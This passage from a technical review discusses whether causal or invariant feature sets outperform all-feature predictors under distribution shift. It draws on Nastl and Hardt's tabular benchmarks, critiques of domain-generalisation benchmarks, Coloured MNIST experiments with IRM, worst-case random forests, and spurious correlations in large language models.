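where they call $x$ the causal feature and $\mathbf{r}$ the non-causal ones. They trained at $s=1$. Using all features was better when $s$ stayed at 1, and using $x$ alone was better when $s$ changed to −1.

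The crossover point is easy to calculate if the features are uncorrelated and have mean zero. Let the noise have variance 1 and let $V$ be the variance of $\mathbf{b}^\top \mathbf{r}$. With unlimited training data, the mean squared error is $1 + (1-s)^2V$ with all features and $1 + s^2V$ with $x$ alone. The two are equal at $s = 1/2$, so the relationship has to lose half its strength before dropping $\mathbf{r}$ helps. (Because $\mathbf{r}$ appears in the equation that produces $y$, the simulation strictly speaking changes the target's own mechanism, not that of a downstream feature.)

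In Nastl and Hardt's simulations, causal features also did better than all features only when the shift was strong. They suggest that predictors using all features may work so well because, if the domains are positive reweightings of one another, the best classifier in one is the best in all. That is true if the weights depend only on the features. But hospitals with flip rates of 0.1 and 0.9 are also reweightings of each other, with different weights for right and wrong marks, and their best classifiers give opposite answers.

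### Benchmarks without harmful shifts

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that most popular benchmarks cannot test robustness to broken correlations. Their evidence is *accuracy on the line*, the common finding that models that are more accurate on data like the training data are also more accurate on shifted data.

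In the hospital example, a model that follows the mark is 90% accurate in training, and one that follows exposure is 75% accurate. At a test hospital with a flip rate of 0.2, the first model's accuracy falls to 80% and the second's stays at 75%, so the ranking doesn't change. At a flip rate of 0.9, the first model's accuracy falls to 10% while the second's is still 75%, and the ranking reverses. Salaudeen and colleagues derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to expose reliance on a feature like the mark. A 2024 workshop paper by Salaudeen et al., *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, describes the requirement as a correlation that reverses or becomes sufficiently weak relative to the noise.

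The 2025 audit found accuracy on the line in most of the leading datasets. According to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), these datasets came from DomainBed and WILDS. *OoD Bench* (2022) had already noted that researchers concentrated on datasets with little of the correlation reversal found in Coloured MNIST.

Averages can also hide harmful shifts within a benchmark. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched standard test sets for groups of cases where models with higher training accuracy did worse. Some of these groups made up more than half the test set. A search like this will tend to find some groups, so it matters that the cases in each group also had something meaningful in common. Collapsed lungs without a chest drain are a plausible example,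 and a hospital that sees mainly untreated patients would have many such cases.

The audit weakens DomainBed as evidence against invariant methods, but it does not show how often correlations break in practice, because keeping only the datasets where ordinary training fails cannot establish how common such datasets are. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues therefore recommend looking for "natural interventions", such as a pandemic, that disrupt a relationship without a researcher's involvement. Nastl and Hardt think the burden of proof is on supporters of causal methods to provide real datasets where these methods succeed. They suggest two medical tasks: predicting pneumonia deaths outside hospital, and predicting hospital deaths after a change of clinical information system.

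### Misclassified and unrecorded causes

Machlanski and colleagues also examined three of Nastl and Hardt's tasks in which causal features had done especially badly. Many of the supposedly causal features, such as race and place of birth in the income task, were among those whose relationship to the target changed most. For many non-causal features, that relationship changed little or not at all, so using all features adds stable information, as the blood test did in the hospital example. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that the features were misclassified or that unrecorded variables affected both them and the target.

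The relationship between the target and one cause can also change because another cause has become more common, even if both causes are recorded and the mechanism is fixed. Plots of one feature at a time cannot rule this out.

Nastl and Hardt tried to rule out misclassification by testing 500 random subsets of the features in each task. If the true causes were in the data and the other features were harmful, some subset should have done better than the full set. None did significantly better, except for a few in the task about students' answers, and those all left out the skill being tested, which clearly affects whether a student answers correctly. The search is most convincing for the task on lead in children's blood, which has 7 features and so only 127 non-empty subsets. It covers almost none of the possible subsets in the two intensive-care tasks, which have 7,491 features each.

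Zuo and Wang argue that no subset of features can include an unrecorded cause, but that other features may act as proxies for it. This could explain why adding effects of the target helped in all five tasks, but mild shifts could also explain it. The effects were unreliable on their own, doing about as well as a constant in the old domains and, in two of the five tasks, extremely badly in the new ones.

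The mechanism may also differ between places. Nastl and Hardt cite studies in which smaller classes improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee but much less in California.

### Poor estimation

Estimation was a problem for some methods. In Nastl and Hardt's tests, invariant causal prediction, which searches for feature sets with a stable relationship to the target, returned no causes in five of six tasks. But poor estimation cannot be the whole explanation, because predictors using the features Nastl and Hardt chose by hand also did worse than predictors using all features.

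Freni and colleagues (2025) show that a worst-case objective can help on real data if the method suits the problem. They used random forests with such an objective, without searching for causes or invariance, to predict house values in 25 Californian counties from 1990 census data. In each round, they trained on 20 counties and recorded the largest mean squared error among the other five.

| Held-out group | Ordinary forest | Worst-case forest | Worst-case neural network |
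|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1.269 | 1.180 | 1.351 |
| II | 0.525 | 0.653 | 0.919 |
| III | 0.765 | 0.586 | 1.005 |
| IV | 0.785 | 0.758 | 1.366 |
| V | 0.508 | 0.490 | 0.768 |

The worst-case forest did better than the ordinary one in four groups, and the difference was significant in three. It also did better in 126 of 200 tests on randomly chosen groups of five counties. The forest's guarantee covers only mixtures of the training counties, so it did not imply these results. The neural network had the same objective but did worse than the ordinary forest every time. Those two models differ in both type and training procedure, so this comparison does not show which difference caused the worse results.

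Estimation problems are easier to see on Coloured MNIST, because the best possible predictor is known. Zheng and Teng (2026), in *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction*, varied the colour flip rates in training and tested at a rate of 0.9.

| Training flip rates | Ordinary training, test accuracy | IRM, test accuracy | Ordinary training on grey images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.2 | 28.3% | 15.2% | 64.5% |
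| 0.1 and 0.5 | 49.5% | 57.4% | 64.5% |

They conclude that larger differences between training environments help even ordinary training to approach invariant prediction. A simpler explanation is that colour became a worse predictor on average. An equal mix of images with flip rates of 0.1 and 0.5 has the same distribution as a single environment with a flip rate of 0.3. Colour is then right 70% of the time and the digit 75%, so the most accurate classifier follows the digit whenever the two disagree. That classifier would be 75% accurate at every flip rate, so the trained network's 49.5% is due to estimation error.

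IRM's accuracy rose much more, but with training flip rates of 0.1 and 0.2 it reached only 15.2%. Arjovsky's team had reported 66.9% with the same rates, after choosing the settings partly by test accuracy. A second version of IRM in Zheng and Teng's experiment reached 42.8%. Differences this large support the fourth explanation, at least for IRM.

*How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why invariant methods often predict worse than ordinary training. The training environments usually do not identify the invariant features, and even those features may predict poorly in a particular new environment. The paper then studies when causal knowledge helps, given a few labelled records from the new environment. In its linear setting, causal knowledge provides a list of $M$ feature sets that may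 be invariant. The method fits a predictor for each set on the large training sample, then uses $n$ labelled records from the new environment to choose or combine the predictors.

An algorithm can reliably exploit the best candidate if its risk is lower than the others' by at least order $\log(M)/n$, the training sample is large, and the feature distribution changes only to a limited extent. Kostin and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do so with substantially smaller gaps. Choosing the candidate with the lowest error on the new records may require a gap of order $1/\sqrt{n}$. With 100 new records, ignoring constants and logarithms, that is a gap of 0.1 instead of 0.01.

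Causal knowledge is most useful when the causal shift is large, because larger shifts produce larger gaps in risk. At a hospital with a flip rate of 0.9, the training-optimal predictor that uses exposure and mark has a squared-error risk of 0.59, compared with 0.19 for exposure alone. Checking a few diagnoses would usually reveal the difference. At a flip rate of about 0.27, the two risks are equal.

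### Large pretrained models

Large language models can also rely on correlations that later break. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) tests whether a model associates a sentence structure with a subject area. It takes prompts that the model answers correctly, changes the wording, for example by substituting synonyms or antonyms, and compares results within the usual subject area and outside it. High scores with both synonyms and antonyms, combined with a large drop in other subject areas, suggest that the model relies on the structure. The test does not compare ordinary with invariant training, so it does not show whether invariance would solve the problem.

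### Observed shifts and the worst case

A predictor with a worst-case guarantee can still be less accurate on observed shifts, because another predictor may have lower risk in most environments of the class. Nastl and Hardt also report one accuracy figure per task for the held-out data, which can hide a bad result in a single domain. The choice of measure can change how methods rank. The method in *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) was only competitive in average accuracy across domains but had the best accuracy in the worst domain.

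Sixteen tasks are also too few to rule out that causal features occasionally win. They won in none of the sixteen. Even if these tasks were a random sample of real shifts, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of shifts where causal features win would be 17%. The tasks were not a random sample, so the true share could be higher than that.

The results bear on whether the assumed environment class is realistic. Nastl and Hardt conclude that typical tabular datasets are unlikely to meet the theory's assumptions, such as a full record of the causal parents and a fixed mechanism for the target, though they do not dispute the theory itself. In seven tasks, accuracy fell more with causal features. This is consistent with their conclusion but does not prove it, because accuracy can fall under a fixed mechanism if the new domain has more people whose outcomes are hard to predict. A more direct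 check would compare people across domains who have the same values of *all* the supposed causes. If the target is more common among them in one domain than in another, at least one of the two domains is outside the class, regardless of which predictor does better there.
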